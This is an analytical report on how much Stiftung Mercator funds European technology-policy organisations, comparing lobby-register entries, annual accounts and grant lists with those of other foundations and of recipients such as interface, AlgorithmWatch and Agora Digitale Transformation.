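# Stiftung Mercator among the funders of European technology policy

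## The foundations and how their money is counted

Stiftung Mercator is a private charitable foundation in Essen, Germany. It funds work on climate policy, Europe's place in the world, social cohesion and, through a division it has built up since 2021, the digital society. That division pays think tanks, watchdogs and research institutes to study the rules for online platforms, data and artificial intelligence, and to argue for better ones. These organisations sell little and have few paying members, so most of them need foundations or governments to cover their salaries. Their independent staff and budgets, called tech policy capacity here, have fairly few private backers in Berlin and Brussels. Estimates of how much of that capacity Mercator supports depend a good deal on how one counts the money.

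### Where Mercator's money comes from

The Schmidt family, merchants and entrepreneurs from Duisburg, founded Stiftung Mercator in 1996, and it began work in 1997, according to the foundation. Despite its name, it is a limited company (GmbH) with charitable status. Its only shareholder is the Meridian Stiftung, another charitable foundation in Essen. The family finished placing its business assets under the Meridian Stiftung in 2017. A sister foundation in Zurich, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, has the same founders and donors but works independently, and its grants are not part of the German foundation's record.

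Mercator has no endowment large enough to fund its work, so it depends on annual donations. Some come from Meridian and far more from the Cambiata Stiftung, a Zurich foundation that also holds former family assets. Mercator has to publish the sums in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's public register of organisations that try to influence federal politics. The table uses three versions of its entry: the Lobbyregister (2024) for 2023, the March version of the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for 2024, and the July version for 2025.

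| Donations received (million euros) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 62.36 | 67.00 | 58.59 |
| Cambiata Stiftung | 57.39 | 66.99 | 48.59 |
| Meridian Stiftung | not named | not named | 9.99 |

In 2025 Cambiata gave about 48.6 million euros, or 83 percent of the total, and Meridian gave about 10 million. Receipts fell by an eighth from 2024, but Mercator's annual accounts, attached to Dr. Wassermann Audit's *Bestätigungsvermerk* (the auditor's certificate), show donation income rising by 18 percent, from about 50 million euros to 59.0 million. Both records are correct, because Mercator books a donation as income when the donor pledges it and enters it in the lobby register when the cash arrives. Open pledges grew by 0.4 million euros in 2025, exactly the gap between the two totals. In 2024 the gap was 17 million, presumably because Mercator called in many older pledges.

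Those pledges matter more for Mercator's stability than any single year's receipts. At the end of 2025 they totalled 103.2 million euros, about 21 months of donations at that year's rate, and Mercator can call them in at four weeks' notice if it shows that it needs the cash. It had less than a million euros in the bank. It owed 111.5 million euros to projects it had already approved, and had another 9.1 million in project commitments that were not on its balance sheet.

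Organisations that already hold a Mercator grant have reason to be reassured, because the foundation's managers write that sound assets fully cover the approved projects, and a bad year on the stock market does not directly shrink their budget. Renewals are less certain, because the managers also write that Mercator relies chiefly on donations to keep up its grantmaking. Its own capital offers less protection than the balance sheet suggests. The largest item, 96 million euros of "other loans", appears to be money lent to Cambiata, since the fall in interest on the Cambiata loan matches the sum. If Cambiata ran into trouble, Mercator's main income and its main asset would both be in doubt. Cambiata's money is also meant for other recipients, including Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, according to its purpose clause as reproduced in Onlineinfo.ch's *Cambiata Stiftung*.

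### What Mercator wants from digital policy

Stiftung Mercator says its Digital Society programme aims for Germany and Europe to develop and use digital technologies in line with democratic rights and values. It divides the work into democratic digital policy, the digital economy and public debate. On policy, Mercator wants the European Union's large laws on platforms and AI to be enforced by a state that can itself work digitally. On the economy, it objects to the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies and expects them to extend it to AI, because they already hold the users, capital, servers and data. For public debate, it funds communication skills and journalism because it thinks civil society and academia know a lot about digital policy but reach few people outside their own circles.

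In 2025 Stiftung Mercator revised its strategy for the next five years. In describing the digital programme, its annual report singles out competition policy, specifically measures to curb the market power of a few corporations and reduce structural dependence on them. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a new departure. Mercator also approved a project in 2025 by Finanzwende Recherche, the research arm of a financial watchdog, on the risks of Big Tech's move into finance, with competition controls as one of the remedies.

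Mercator also lobbies on the subject in its own name. In the Lobbyregister, it says it wants firmer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets rules of conduct for the largest platforms, and wants the act to cover cloud computing and generative AI. It reported spending just under 200,000 euros on lobbying on all subjects in 2025 and having three full-time lobbying posts.

### The other funders

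A grantmaking foundation mainly gives money to other organisations, while an operating foundation mainly runs its own projects with its own staff. Mercator is a grantmaking foundation, but it also wholly owns several non-profit companies, including the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, so part of its spending on digital policy goes to organisations it controls.

Bertelsmann Stiftung, in Gütersloh, gets its income mainly from its shares in the media group Bertelsmann. It is an operating foundation whose own staff write the studies and run the projects, so an outside think tank is more likely to work or compete with it than to receive money from it. In technology policy it argues for algorithms and AI that serve the common good, especially in public administration.

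Robert Bosch Stiftung, in Stuttgart, owns most of the capital of the engineering company Bosch and is funded by the dividends. It makes grants and runs its own institutions, including a hospital. Its main fields have long been health, education and global issues, and its interest in AI comes largely from its concern for democracy.

Luminate, a grantmaker in London, spends money from the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam. It aims to limit the power of large technology companies over public debate and people's data.

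Open Society Foundations, based in New York, is George Soros's grantmaking network. Its interest in technology comes from its human rights work on surveillance, discrimination by automated systems and the power of platforms. In 2023 it announced a reorganisation that cut back much of its work in the European Union, so older lists of European funders probably overstate its current importance.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and adviser in San Francisco, was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing more than 4 billion dollars since 2014. Its concern in technology policy is AI safety, chiefly the risk that advanced systems cause catastrophic harm, which is quite different from Mercator's concern about market power.

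According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation worked for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, then began to run funds with many donors. Outsiders still treated it as another name for Good Ventures or confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" in its old name no longer fit either, because as it grew it had stopped publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts. The move to many donors is a smaller change for AI policy than it sounds, because the more than 300 million dollars that outside donors had given on its advice went mostly to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The relaunch also replaced the central grants database with featured grants presented by each fund, which may matter more to anyone who counts grants.

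The European AI & Society Fund, in Brussels, pools money from several foundations and makes grants under one strategy. Since 2020, it has supported civil society groups' work on AI. It aims to give these groups a say in how Europe writes and enforces its rules. The Network of European Foundations, a Brussels association, hosts the Fund and receives grants on its behalf.

That arrangement lets a small organisation avoid seeking money from each foundation separately, and it lets a foundation support a field it has no staff to follow. It also makes the money harder to trace. A foundation lists a payment to the Network of European Foundations, the Fund lists a grant to a watchdog, and the watchdog's accounts list money from the Fund. Adding up the three lists counts the same money more than once, and the watchdog's accounts alone do not mention the foundation.

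### One grant, three yearly figures

Grants also differ in what the recipient may do with them. Project funding pays for one named piece of work, with its own budget and end date. Core funding pays for an organisation's general work, such as the director's salary, bookkeeping or a quick response to an unexpected legislative proposal. Losing a core grant can put the whole organisation at risk, rather than a single project. Two funders that give an organisation the same sum can therefore differ greatly in how much it depends on them.

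Stiftung Mercator calls its core grants institutional funding. In 2025 it approved one for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin watchdog for automated decision-making, and it gives the grant's term as July 2026 to June 2030. The grant therefore counted toward Mercator's 2025 total, before its term had begun.

A hypothetical grant with the same dates shows how this affects the figures. Suppose a foundation promises a think tank 1.2 million euros in autumn 2025 for the four years from July 2026. It transfers the money in four unequal instalments, one each July. The think tank spreads the income evenly over the 48 months, at 25,000 euros a month.

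| Thousand euros | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (promised in the year) | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Payment (sent in the year) | 0 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Recognised income (booked by the recipient) | 0 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 1,200 |

The grant's total is the same in every list, but it is divided differently across the years. For 2026, the amount is zero, 400,000 euros or 150,000 euros, depending on the list. Recipients also book income differently. A small association that keeps simple cash accounts records the whole instalment when it arrives, so its recognised income equals the payment.

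The choice also affects the funding share, which is one funder's part of an organisation's money in a year. If the think tank receives 800,000 euros in donations in 2026, including the instalment of 400,000, and another 800,000 euros from ministries and contracts, the foundation's share is 50 percent of donations and 25 percent of total income. Both figures are fair descriptions as long as the base is stated. It would be wrong to divide the approval of 1.2 million euros by one year's income, because the resulting 75 percent is not the foundation's share in any year.

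### What the lobby register discloses

The lobby register comes closest to a common standard for recipients in Germany. It opened in January 2022, and a reform tightened it in March 2024. Allianz Rechtssicherheit's *Handreichung Lobbyregister 2024* (2024) warns non-profits that, since the reform, registered organisations can no longer refuse to give financial details. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's amended *Lobbyregistergesetz* (2021) requires each organisation to rank its main sources of income, upload its annual accounts and report its total donations in bands of 10,000 euros. The organisation must also name, with a band for the amount, any donor who gave more than 10,000 euros in the year and more than 10 percent of all donations.

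Reporting donations in bands hides little. If a donor falls in the band from 90,001 to 100,000 euros and total donations in the band from 790,001 to 800,000, the donor's share is between 11.3 and 12.7 percent. The 10 percent threshold for naming donors hides much more. At most nine donors can exceed it, and in a large organisation even a large gift can fall below it. Mercator's entry for 2023, for example, does not name the donors of just under 5 million euros, because none of them gave more than a tenth of the total. The rules are stricter for public money. An organisation with 5 million euros in donations must name a ministry that gives it 15,000 euros but may leave out a foundation that gives it 450,000.

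In the lobby register, a donor's share is calculated from donations alone, which overstates the donor's weight in organisations that live on public grants. If an institute raises 50,000 euros privately and receives 2 million from ministries, a donor of 30,000 euros supplies 60 percent of its donations but under 2 percent of its money. "Donations" now also include sponsorship, as IWW's *Verschärfung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* notes. The Bundestag's official guide, *Handbuch für Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertreter zur Eintragung in das Lobbyregister* (Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues, 2024), tells organisations to enter what they received in the last completed financial year. Register figures are therefore closest to a foundation's payments and will not match its approvals for the same year.

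Some organisations may not appear in the register at all. Organisations must register if they lobby the Bundestag or the federal government regularly, on a lasting basis or for clients, or if they make more than 30 contacts in three months. A watchdog in Brussels that talks only to EU institutions does not have to register, nor does an institute that gives expert advice only when members of parliament ask for it. In its own entry, Lobbyregister (2026), the German transparency group LobbyControl calls the 2024 reform a clear improvement, but it wants the law to cover contacts with ministry staff below the heads of division as well.

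Even a complete register entry gives little idea of what a donation was for. The law requires a short description, and Mercator used one word per donor, "Zuwendung" (contribution), for the 58.6 million euros it received in 2025. Readers cannot tell core funding from project funding, or a one-year gift from the second of four instalments. Comparing years would help, but old versions are removed from the public register after 18 months, so a longer series exists only where somebody has saved them.

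## What the foundations' own accounts and grant lists show

### How much Mercator gives

Stiftung Mercator booked 56.9 million euros of project funding as an expense in 2025, up from 53.4 million in 2024, according to accounts certified by Dr. Wassermann Audit. It approved new projects worth 61.3 million euros in 2025. Mercator records approved grants as liabilities for their whole term, so the two 2025 figures should be close. Project commitments kept off its balance sheet probably account for part of the gap.

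Mercator's accounts do not include a figure for cash paid out, but their other figures suggest payments of roughly 60 million euros during the year, net of refunds. Mercator began the year owing 118.4 million euros to approved projects, added 56.9 million and ended it owing 111.5 million, so it cleared about 63.9 million of debt. Subtracting 3.8 million for cancelled commitments and refunds gives the estimate. It could be off by a few million, partly because Mercator absorbed a research subsidiary that year.

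Stiftung Mercator's publications give different numbers of projects. For 2025, the annual report has 80 new projects and the management report attached to the accounts has 82, both totalling 61.3 million euros. For 2024, the annual report has 108 projects worth about 58.5 million euros, while the management report has 122 worth 53.4 million. The annual report's sum includes follow-up commitments, which could explain why it is higher, but not why the management report has more projects for less money. The 53.4 million is also the amount Mercator booked as project funding that year, so it may not be the total for approved projects.

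Stiftung Mercator's running totals of supported projects fit the annual reports better than the management report. The foundation had supported about 2,050 projects by the end of 2023, 2,160 by the end of 2024 and 2,240 by the end of 2025. Approvals grew by 15 percent in 2025 according to the management report, but by only 5 percent according to the annual reports. In the annual reports, the average new project also grew, from about 540,000 euros in 2024 to about 770,000 in 2025, so Mercator was making fewer and larger grants.

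Mercator's managers expect project spending to rise again in 2026 because the foundation plans to expand its grantmaking. They write that its donors have already promised the money.

### The digital grants

The accounts do not divide project funding by programme, but the annual reports list new projects alphabetically, with each project's recipient, amount, term and programme. The table shows the Digital Society grants with titles from A to "Common Grounds Forum" in the 2025 list and from A to "Big-Techs" in the 2024 list.

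| Approved | Recipient | Purpose | Euros | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AlgorithmWatch | Core funding | 1,650,000 | 48 |
| 2025 | Democracy Reporting International | Online information and European elections | 1,000,000 | 36 |
| 2025 | Bundesverband Materialwirtschaft, Einkauf und Logistik | Reform of public IT procurement | 598,500 | 24 |
| 2025 | Finanzwende Recherche | Big Tech in finance, second project | 330,000 | 24 |
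| 2025 | Gesellschaft für Informatik | Youth forum on digital policy | 100,000 | 3 |
| 2024 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Disinformation in election videos and audio | 257,000 | 18 |
| 2024 | Network of European Foundations | Transatlantic exchange on AI policy | 250,000 | 14 |
| 2024 | Finanzwende Recherche | Big Tech in finance, first project | 173,300 | 16 |
| 2024 | Rebalance Now | Building up a competition policy group | 100,000 | 15 |

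The five grants from 2025 add up to 3,678,500 euros, or 6 percent of everything Mercator approved that year. The four from 2024 add up to 780,300 euros. Both sums are lower bounds, because they cover only part of the alphabetical list. Digital Society is one of four programmes, and an equal split of the 2025 approvals would give it about 15 million euros, though Mercator may well divide the money unevenly.

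The first ten projects alphabetically in the 2025 list total 11.5 million euros, and the five digital ones make up 32 percent of that. But 7 million of the total is a single grant to a network that teaches German pupils about China, and without it the digital share would be 82 percent. These ten projects are therefore not a reliable basis for estimating the digital share of the whole list. The much larger digital sum for 2025 is not evidence of growth either, because AlgorithmWatch and Democracy Reporting International account for nearly all of the difference.

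Four of the five 2025 grants continue earlier work. Three fund the second phase of a named project, and the fourth follows a smaller grant to Finanzwende. Finanzwende's first project studied how large technology companies were moving into finance. The second is to propose better supervision, and it receives about 13,750 euros a month instead of 10,800. One newcomer, Rebalance Now, which campaigns against monopoly power, started with 100,000 euros for 15 months. Mercator seems to test organisations with a modest sum and commit more once it knows them, though nine grants are a small sample.

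Most of these grants pay for named projects. AlgorithmWatch's grant is core funding, and is by far the largest and longest of the nine. Rebalance Now's grant is close to core funding, since it pays for expertise and networks. The usual term is one to three years. This fits Stiftung Mercator's *Committed to a resilient democracy and society*, which describes the foundation's funding as typically multi-year and names research institutions, civil society organisations and think tanks as the main recipients.

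Not all of the digital money supports tech policy capacity in the narrow sense. The grant for IT procurement went to an association of purchasing managers, which is to develop reforms with public administrators, researchers, companies and civil society. The grant for the youth forum went to Germany's professional society for computer scientists. The other three grants from 2025 went to organisations that watch or study technology and power from outside, and total just under 3 million euros.

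Much of the work concerns enforcing existing EU laws. Democracy Reporting International is to monitor online information, especially around European elections, and feed the results into enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, was to develop research methods using video and audio from two German elections, and to work out how independent researchers could use their right under the Digital Services Act to access platform data.

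Competition policy receives a smaller share of the money than Mercator's strategy would suggest. The two Finanzwende grants and the one to Rebalance Now make up 14 percent of the nine grants by value, or 19 percent if the transatlantic project, which also covers AI regulation and industrial policy, is included. The lists may be too early to reflect the new strategy, which starts in 2026 and, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Start of the new five-year strategy period*, also aims to curb platform business models that undermine democracy.

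Mercator has also paid for academic work on AI and for research on the field it funds. In a project called Desirable Digitalisation, researchers ask how to assess whether an AI system violates fundamental rights (University of Bonn, 2022). Mercator's digital division also commissioned *Die digitalpolitische Zivilgesellschaft* (Stiftung Mercator, 2024), a study of how German civil society groups take part in policymaking and advocacy. The study closes with a "new paradigm" for funders, so Mercator evidently thinks about the field as a whole as well as single projects.

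### Robert Bosch Stiftung's year of AI

Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Foundation, Facts & Figures* (2026) puts the foundation's 2025 funding at 194.9 million euros, more than three times Mercator's. But 123.6 million of that went to health, including 96.1 million for the foundation's own hospital and health campus in Stuttgart. The remaining 71.3 million, which is much closer to Mercator's budget, went to global issues (38.4 million), education (18.7 million) and other work such as aid to Ukraine and the foundation's academy in Berlin (14.1 million).

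None of the budget lines is for digital policy or AI. The nearest is probably democracy, at 5.9 million euros, which presumably also pays for local dialogue projects unrelated to technology. The foundation reports its spending by field rather than by grant, so the typical size of a digital grant is unknown.

The headline total fell by 11 percent from 2024, when the foundation invested almost 219 million euros, about 151 million of it in health, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). Health accounts for the whole decline, as everything else together rose slightly, from about 68 million to 71 million. In the income statement, however, charitable expenses rose from 178.3 million to 198.1 million, and the foundation does not reconcile the two sets of figures. For 2025, at least, the headline figure is close to the amount paid out, because unpaid commitments grew by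 4 million euros and the remaining 194.1 million of expenses must have been paid.

In February 2026 the Robert Bosch Stiftung made AI its main theme for the year. In its press release *Between Opportunities and Risks* (2026), it promised about 17 million euros in 2026 to promote the use of digital technologies such as AI for the common good. The press release also mentions 8 million euros for initiatives that use digital technology for everyone's benefit and promote transparent development, but it does not explain how the two sums relate. The 8 million could be new money within the 17 million, with existing projects making up the rest, but that is a guess.

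Little of the 17 million may reach technology policy. The foundation's examples include a showroom for digital health products and M.E.T.A., a programme with Stanford University that trains people to teach teachers about AI. It aims to train about 60 trainers and, through them, reach more than 2,000 teachers by the end of 2026. These projects prepare people to use AI, but do not pay anyone to scrutinise it or argue about its regulation. The only policy channel the foundation names, both in the press release and in Robert Bosch Stiftung's *AI in the Service of the Common Good* (2026), is the European AI & Society Fund.

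The foundation has not restructured around its new theme, AI. It has no digital department, and its organisation chart still lists departments for health, education, global issues, Ukraine and what it calls futures and networks. Its theme for 2025 was democracy, and it may choose another for 2027. A think tank could reasonably hope for a project grant while AI is the theme, but it would be unwise to hire permanent staff on the assumption that such funding will continue.

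### Bertelsmann Stiftung's in-house work

Bertelsmann Stiftung spent 76.2 million euros in 2025, according to preliminary figures in its *Review of our work in 2025*. Its Digitalization and the Common Good programme cost about 1.8 million, down 7 percent from 1.9 million in 2024. It is the smallest of the foundation's six main programmes, with about a fifth of the education programme's budget. A separate centre works on data management, so that figure slightly understates the foundation's digital work.

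These are operating costs, so they are not directly comparable with a grants budget. A million-euro grant from Mercator lets AlgorithmWatch hire people, choose its own questions and publish conclusions that Mercator dislikes. When Bertelsmann spends the same amount on a digital project, the research may be equally good, but the expertise and control stay mostly in Gütersloh, and the money does not sustain an independent organisation.

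Some of Bertelsmann Stiftung's money goes to outside organisations. Its education programme, for example, commissioned a study from Fulda University of Applied Sciences, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. Such a commission provides income for an institute, but the foundation sets the question and the institute has to deliver a particular product. Without a list of these contracts, one cannot say how much of the 1.8 million euros works like a grant.

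The comparison is also complicated by Mercator's project funding figure, which excludes its own staff. They cost 6.5 million euros in 2025 and do some of what Bertelsmann's staff do, such as planning programmes and running events. Mercator had 86 employees on average that year, while Bertelsmann has 337 and a total budget only moderately larger. A fair comparison of effort would add the cost of Mercator's digital team to its grants, while one of support for other organisations would exclude Bertelsmann's in-house costs.

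The two foundations' themes overlap more than their methods. Bertelsmann Stiftung regards data as a source of economic and social power and wants to reduce the imbalance in that power. It proposes clearer rules, better infrastructure and pilot projects that make data usable for the common good, and it trains organisations to use AI responsibly. Mercator has a similar complaint about concentrated power but funds groups that want competition authorities and regulators to act against the companies that hold it.

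### Funders with other priorities

Among the international funders, Luminate has the aims closest to Mercator's. A group working on platform rules could plausibly apply to both. If both funded it, they would share the cost of the same staff, and a cut by one would put more pressure on the other.

Open Society Foundations used to be another obvious place to apply. Its 2023 cuts in the European Union make new money less likely, but a grant approved before the cuts may appear in a recipient's accounts for several more years. The cuts covered far more than technology, so we can't judge from them alone how much European digital funding survived.

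Coefficient Giving is mainly concerned about catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. A funder with that concern will look for people who can test the most capable models and write rules for their developers. Mercator's grants mostly address harm that is already happening or imminent, such as the manipulation of election debates and governments' dependence on a few suppliers.

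Stiftung Mercator's announcement of an online debate on Europe's AI strategy, planned for August 2026, shows how the foundation frames the subject. One speaker was a co-author of Europe 2031, a scenario that assumes a future led by the most advanced AI and proposes more investment, more computing power and, under certain conditions, partnerships with American providers. The other was the director of Open Markets Europe, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The announcement mentions critics' worries about energy use, weaker protection for workers and dependence on Big Tech, but does not mention catastrophic accidents or loss of control.

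Funders with these two concerns can still support the same organisation. The AI Act sets rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing, where people worry most about discrimination, and separately requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and limit large-scale risks. A think tank with expertise on the whole law could ask Mercator to fund one part of its work and Coefficient Giving to fund the other. But it might struggle to please both on some questions. For example, a funder worried about monopoly may welcome powerful models that anyone can download, while one worried about catastrophe may consider them dangerous.

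Coefficient Giving now features only a selection of its grants, so adding up the European ones would give at best a lower bound on its European funding. A funder is also likely to feature the grants it is proudest of, so the selection is a poor guide to the usual size or length of its grants.

### Comparing the figures

The table covers the three German foundations. "Paid" here includes what a foundation spent on its own work, and "budgeted" means planned.

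| Foundation | What the figure covers | Year | Million euros | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercator | New projects, all fields | 2025 | 61.3 | Approved |
| Mercator | Project funding, all fields | 2025 | 56.9 | Approved, as booked in the accounts |
| Mercator | Project funding, all fields | 2025 | about 60 | Paid, estimated |
| Mercator | Digital grants, A to early C only | 2025 | at least 3.7 | Approved |
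| Robert Bosch | All fields | 2025 | 194.9 | Paid, approximately |
| Robert Bosch | All fields except health | 2025 | 71.3 | Paid, approximately |
| Robert Bosch | Digital technologies and AI | 2026 | about 17 | Budgeted |
| Bertelsmann | All fields | 2025 | 76.2 | Paid, preliminary, mostly in-house |
| Bertelsmann | Digital programme | 2025 | 1.8 | Paid, mostly in-house |

The safest comparison is between Mercator's estimated payments, about 60 million euros, and Robert Bosch Stiftung's spending outside health, about 71 million euros. The two are similar in size, although Bosch's figure includes spending on some of its own institutions.

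Spreading Mercator's grants over their terms allows a rough comparison with Bertelsmann's digital programme. The four multi-year digital grants from 2025 come to about 1.2 million euros for 2027, two thirds of what Bertelsmann's programme cost in 2025. These four grants are only a fraction of one year's approvals. Mercator is also still paying digital grants from earlier years and will approve more, so its yearly digital spending is very probably higher than Bertelsmann's.

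Robert Bosch Stiftung's 17 million euros and Mercator's 3.7 million are not comparable. Bosch's figure is planned for a single year and includes health and education projects, while Mercator's is part of a list of commitments that run until 2030. The table also cannot show where Mercator stands among all the main funders, because it has no rows for Luminate, Open Society Foundations or Coefficient Giving. These three work on several continents, so their worldwide totals would be a poor measure of their funding for digital policy in Europe. A fair figure would require counting their grants by recipient, and any of them might give more than Mercator.

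## What recipients' accounts show in Berlin and Brussels

### The funders that meet at interface

Six of the seven funders compared here appear on the 2024 funder list of interface, a Berlin think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Its staff study platform regulation, cybersecurity, computer chips, AI and surveillance, and their pay makes up 78 percent of its spending. interface's *Financial Transparency* lists an amount and a purpose for every funder. The table shows these six and the Hewlett Foundation, an American grantmaker that tops the list.

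| Funder | Thousand euros, 2024 | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett | 471 | Core funding | Unrestricted |
| Hewlett | 135 | Cybersecurity | Tied to the programme |
| Luminate | 350 | Core funding | Unrestricted |
| Mercator | 305 | Platforms, chips, data science | Tied to the programmes |
| Coefficient Giving | 219 | Data science, chips, core funding | Unrestricted |
| Open Society Foundations | 139 | Digital rights and surveillance | Tied to the programme |
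| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 100 | Core funding | Unrestricted |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | 3 | Fee for work on platforms | Restricted |

Only the European AI & Society Fund is missing. Bertelsmann paid a small fee, as one would expect from an operating foundation. The Bosch grant is more surprising, because it was core funding and came two years before the foundation made AI its theme. Mercator and Coefficient Giving both paid for the data science unit and the work on chips, despite their different concerns about technology.

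On this list, about 1.2 million of the 2 million euros from foundations is unrestricted, and none of that comes from Mercator. Losing Mercator's funding would therefore threaten particular teams first, while losing Hewlett's or Luminate's would also threaten management and bookkeeping. But interface describes Mercator's money in the lobby register as partly institutional funding, so the distinction between restricted and unrestricted money may be less clear than the list suggests.

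### Mercator's share of interface's money

In the Lobbyregister, interface reports receiving between 580,001 and 590,000 euros from Mercator in 2024, nearly twice the 305,000 euros listed on its website. Mercator's share of interface's funding that year could be 16, 25 or 43 percent.

| Mercator's money in 2024 | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 305,000 euros, website | Total income on the website, 1.86 million | 16 percent |
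| About 585,000 euros, lobby register | Total income in the annual accounts, 2.33 million | 25 percent |
| About 585,000 euros, lobby register | Donations in the lobby register, 1.37 million | 43 percent |

The website's figures are also inconsistent with each other. The foundation grants on its list add up to 1.99 million euros, but the summary at the top of the page shows only 1.35 million from foundations. Adding the summary's 25,000 euros of company donations gives 1.37 million, which matches the total donations in the register, so only the detailed list is out of line with the other two.

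The register entry lists only two donors, Mercator and the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, a German science foundation. Hewlett's 606,000 euros would be 44 percent of the donations reported there, far above the threshold for naming a donor, and Luminate and Coefficient Giving would also exceed it. The register shows at least 180,000 euros from Carl Zeiss, more than the 32,000 on the website.

Different ways of counting income might explain this. Organisations are supposed to enter money in the register for the year it arrives. The *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, interface's annual accounts, records as debt the donations that interface might have to repay, which came to 1.23 million euros at the end of 2024. The organisation presumably counts much of its grant money as income only when it spends it. If Hewlett paid for several years in advance in 2023, the money spent in 2024 would be on the website's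 list but not in the register entry for 2024. Mercator and Carl Zeiss money that arrived in 2024 for later use would have the opposite effect.

It is also possible that interface simply left Hewlett's core grant out of both the website's summary and the register. Total income in the accounts is 471,775 euros higher than on the website, almost exactly the size of that grant, though the match could be a coincidence. If the grant was left out, Mercator's share of donations in 2024 would be about 32 percent, not 43. A large Hewlett payment in the register entry for 2023 would make the first explanation more likely.

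For 2025, interface reports between 890,001 and 900,000 euros from Mercator in the Lobbyregister. That is about 55 percent of interface's donations and 38 percent of its total income of 2.37 million euros. Mercator's payments rose by roughly 310,000 euros, while donations from other donors fell from about 790,000 to 720,000 euros.

The 38 percent figure is cash received from Mercator divided by booked income, some of which came from money received earlier. A reserve of 366,000 euros in unspent donations fell to zero during 2025. Mercator's share of the donations and large federal grants that arrived that year was about 48 percent.

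A single year's figures can also mislead, since some of the 2025 money may be for work in 2026. Over both years, Mercator supplied about half of the donations in the register and 31 percent of total income in the accounts. These are probably the fairest figures available, though the share of donations is too high if the Hewlett grant is missing from the register.

### AlgorithmWatch

Mercator has been one of several similar donors to AlgorithmWatch, the watchdog to which it promised 1.65 million euros in core funding. According to the Lobbyregister, Mercator gave between 230,001 and 240,000 euros in 2025, about 12 percent of donations. The Alfred Landecker Foundation and the Schöpflin Stiftung each gave between 270,001 and 280,000 euros. A federal ministry also gave a grant of more than 420,000 euros for a project on democracy. Mercator's share of the donations and that grant combined was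 about 10 percent.

Spread evenly over four years, the new grant comes to 412,500 euros a year, or 18 percent of what AlgorithmWatch received in donations and federal money in 2025. If the grant replaces Mercator's earlier support and other income stays the same, Mercator will become the largest donor, and its share of donations will rise from 12 to about 20 percent. The grant's first full year will be 2027.

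Several of interface's funders have also supported AlgorithmWatch. Schöpflin Stiftung's funding profile, *AlgorithmWatch*, lists Mercator, Bosch, Bertelsmann, Open Society and the European AI Fund (now the European AI & Society Fund) among the co-funders. The profile is undated, so some of them may no longer fund the organisation. It also gives Schöpflin's own support as 215,000 euros a year, well below the foundation's 2025 figure in the register.

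### Agora Digitale Transformation

Agora Digitale Transformation, the think tank that Mercator owns, works on digital government and public debate. In 2025 Mercator gave it between 1,080,001 and 1,090,000 euros, about 96 percent of its donations, according to the Lobbyregister. The only other donor it named gave less than 50,000. The federal digital ministry paid it 380,001 to 390,000 euros for research on how ministries can measure the effects of their work. Mercator's money made up about 71 percent of donations and public grants combined.

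The ministry's project ran its pilots until the end of 2025. Unless Agora has found another public grant, it will probably depend more on Mercator in 2026.

Agora also reported spending more on lobbying in 2025, between 140,001 and 150,000 euros, while interface and AlgorithmWatch each reported between 30,001 and 40,000. Agora's registered lobbying that year was mostly about how the new government should organise itself, including the role of a digital ministry.

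### The Humboldt Institute

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) is a research institute in Berlin, founded in 2011. In October 2025 it announced 4 million euros from Mercator, the Joachim Herz Foundation and the Foundation Science and Democracy, its first joint core funding from three foundations (HIIG, 2025). Google had been its main funder until 2023, though the more precise German version of the announcement (HIIG, 2025) applies this only to institutional funding. The institute also raises around 3 million euros a year for individual projects.

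The announcement does not give each foundation's contribution or the length of the grant. If the three paid equal amounts over four years, Mercator would contribute about 333,000 euros a year, or 8 percent of roughly 4 million in yearly funding. Even if Mercator paid nearly all of the grant over the same period, its share would be below 25 percent. A shorter grant period would raise these figures.

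HIIG's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2025 bis zum 31.12.2025* (2026) names no donors, so it does not settle the matter. It does report an average of 38 employees in 2025, which gives the institute sizeable capacity for tech policy work. Mercator probably matters more to HIIG than the 8 percent figure suggests, because core funding can pay for directors and for research between projects, and the institute had lost its main source of core funding.

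### A yardstick from China research

Mercator wholly owns MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, according to accounts certified by Dr. Wassermann Audit. It supplied 52.6 percent of the institute's budget of 3.96 million euros in 2024, according to MERICS's *Transparency*, and has promised it 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. The German government decided in 2024 to add 500,000 euros a year, and Bosch and Bertelsmann have helped fund research projects.

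The table compares MERICS with the technology groups. The last column uses total income for interface and MERICS. For Agora and AlgorithmWatch, it uses donations plus the public grants they named, which leaves out any smaller income.

| Recipient and year | From Mercator, euros | Share of donations | Share of total, or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora Digitale Transformation, 2025 | About 1,085,000 | 96 percent | 71 percent |
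| MERICS, 2024 | About 2,084,000 | Not published | 53 percent |
| interface, 2025 | About 895,000 | 55 percent | 38 percent |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | About 235,000 | 12 percent | 10 percent |

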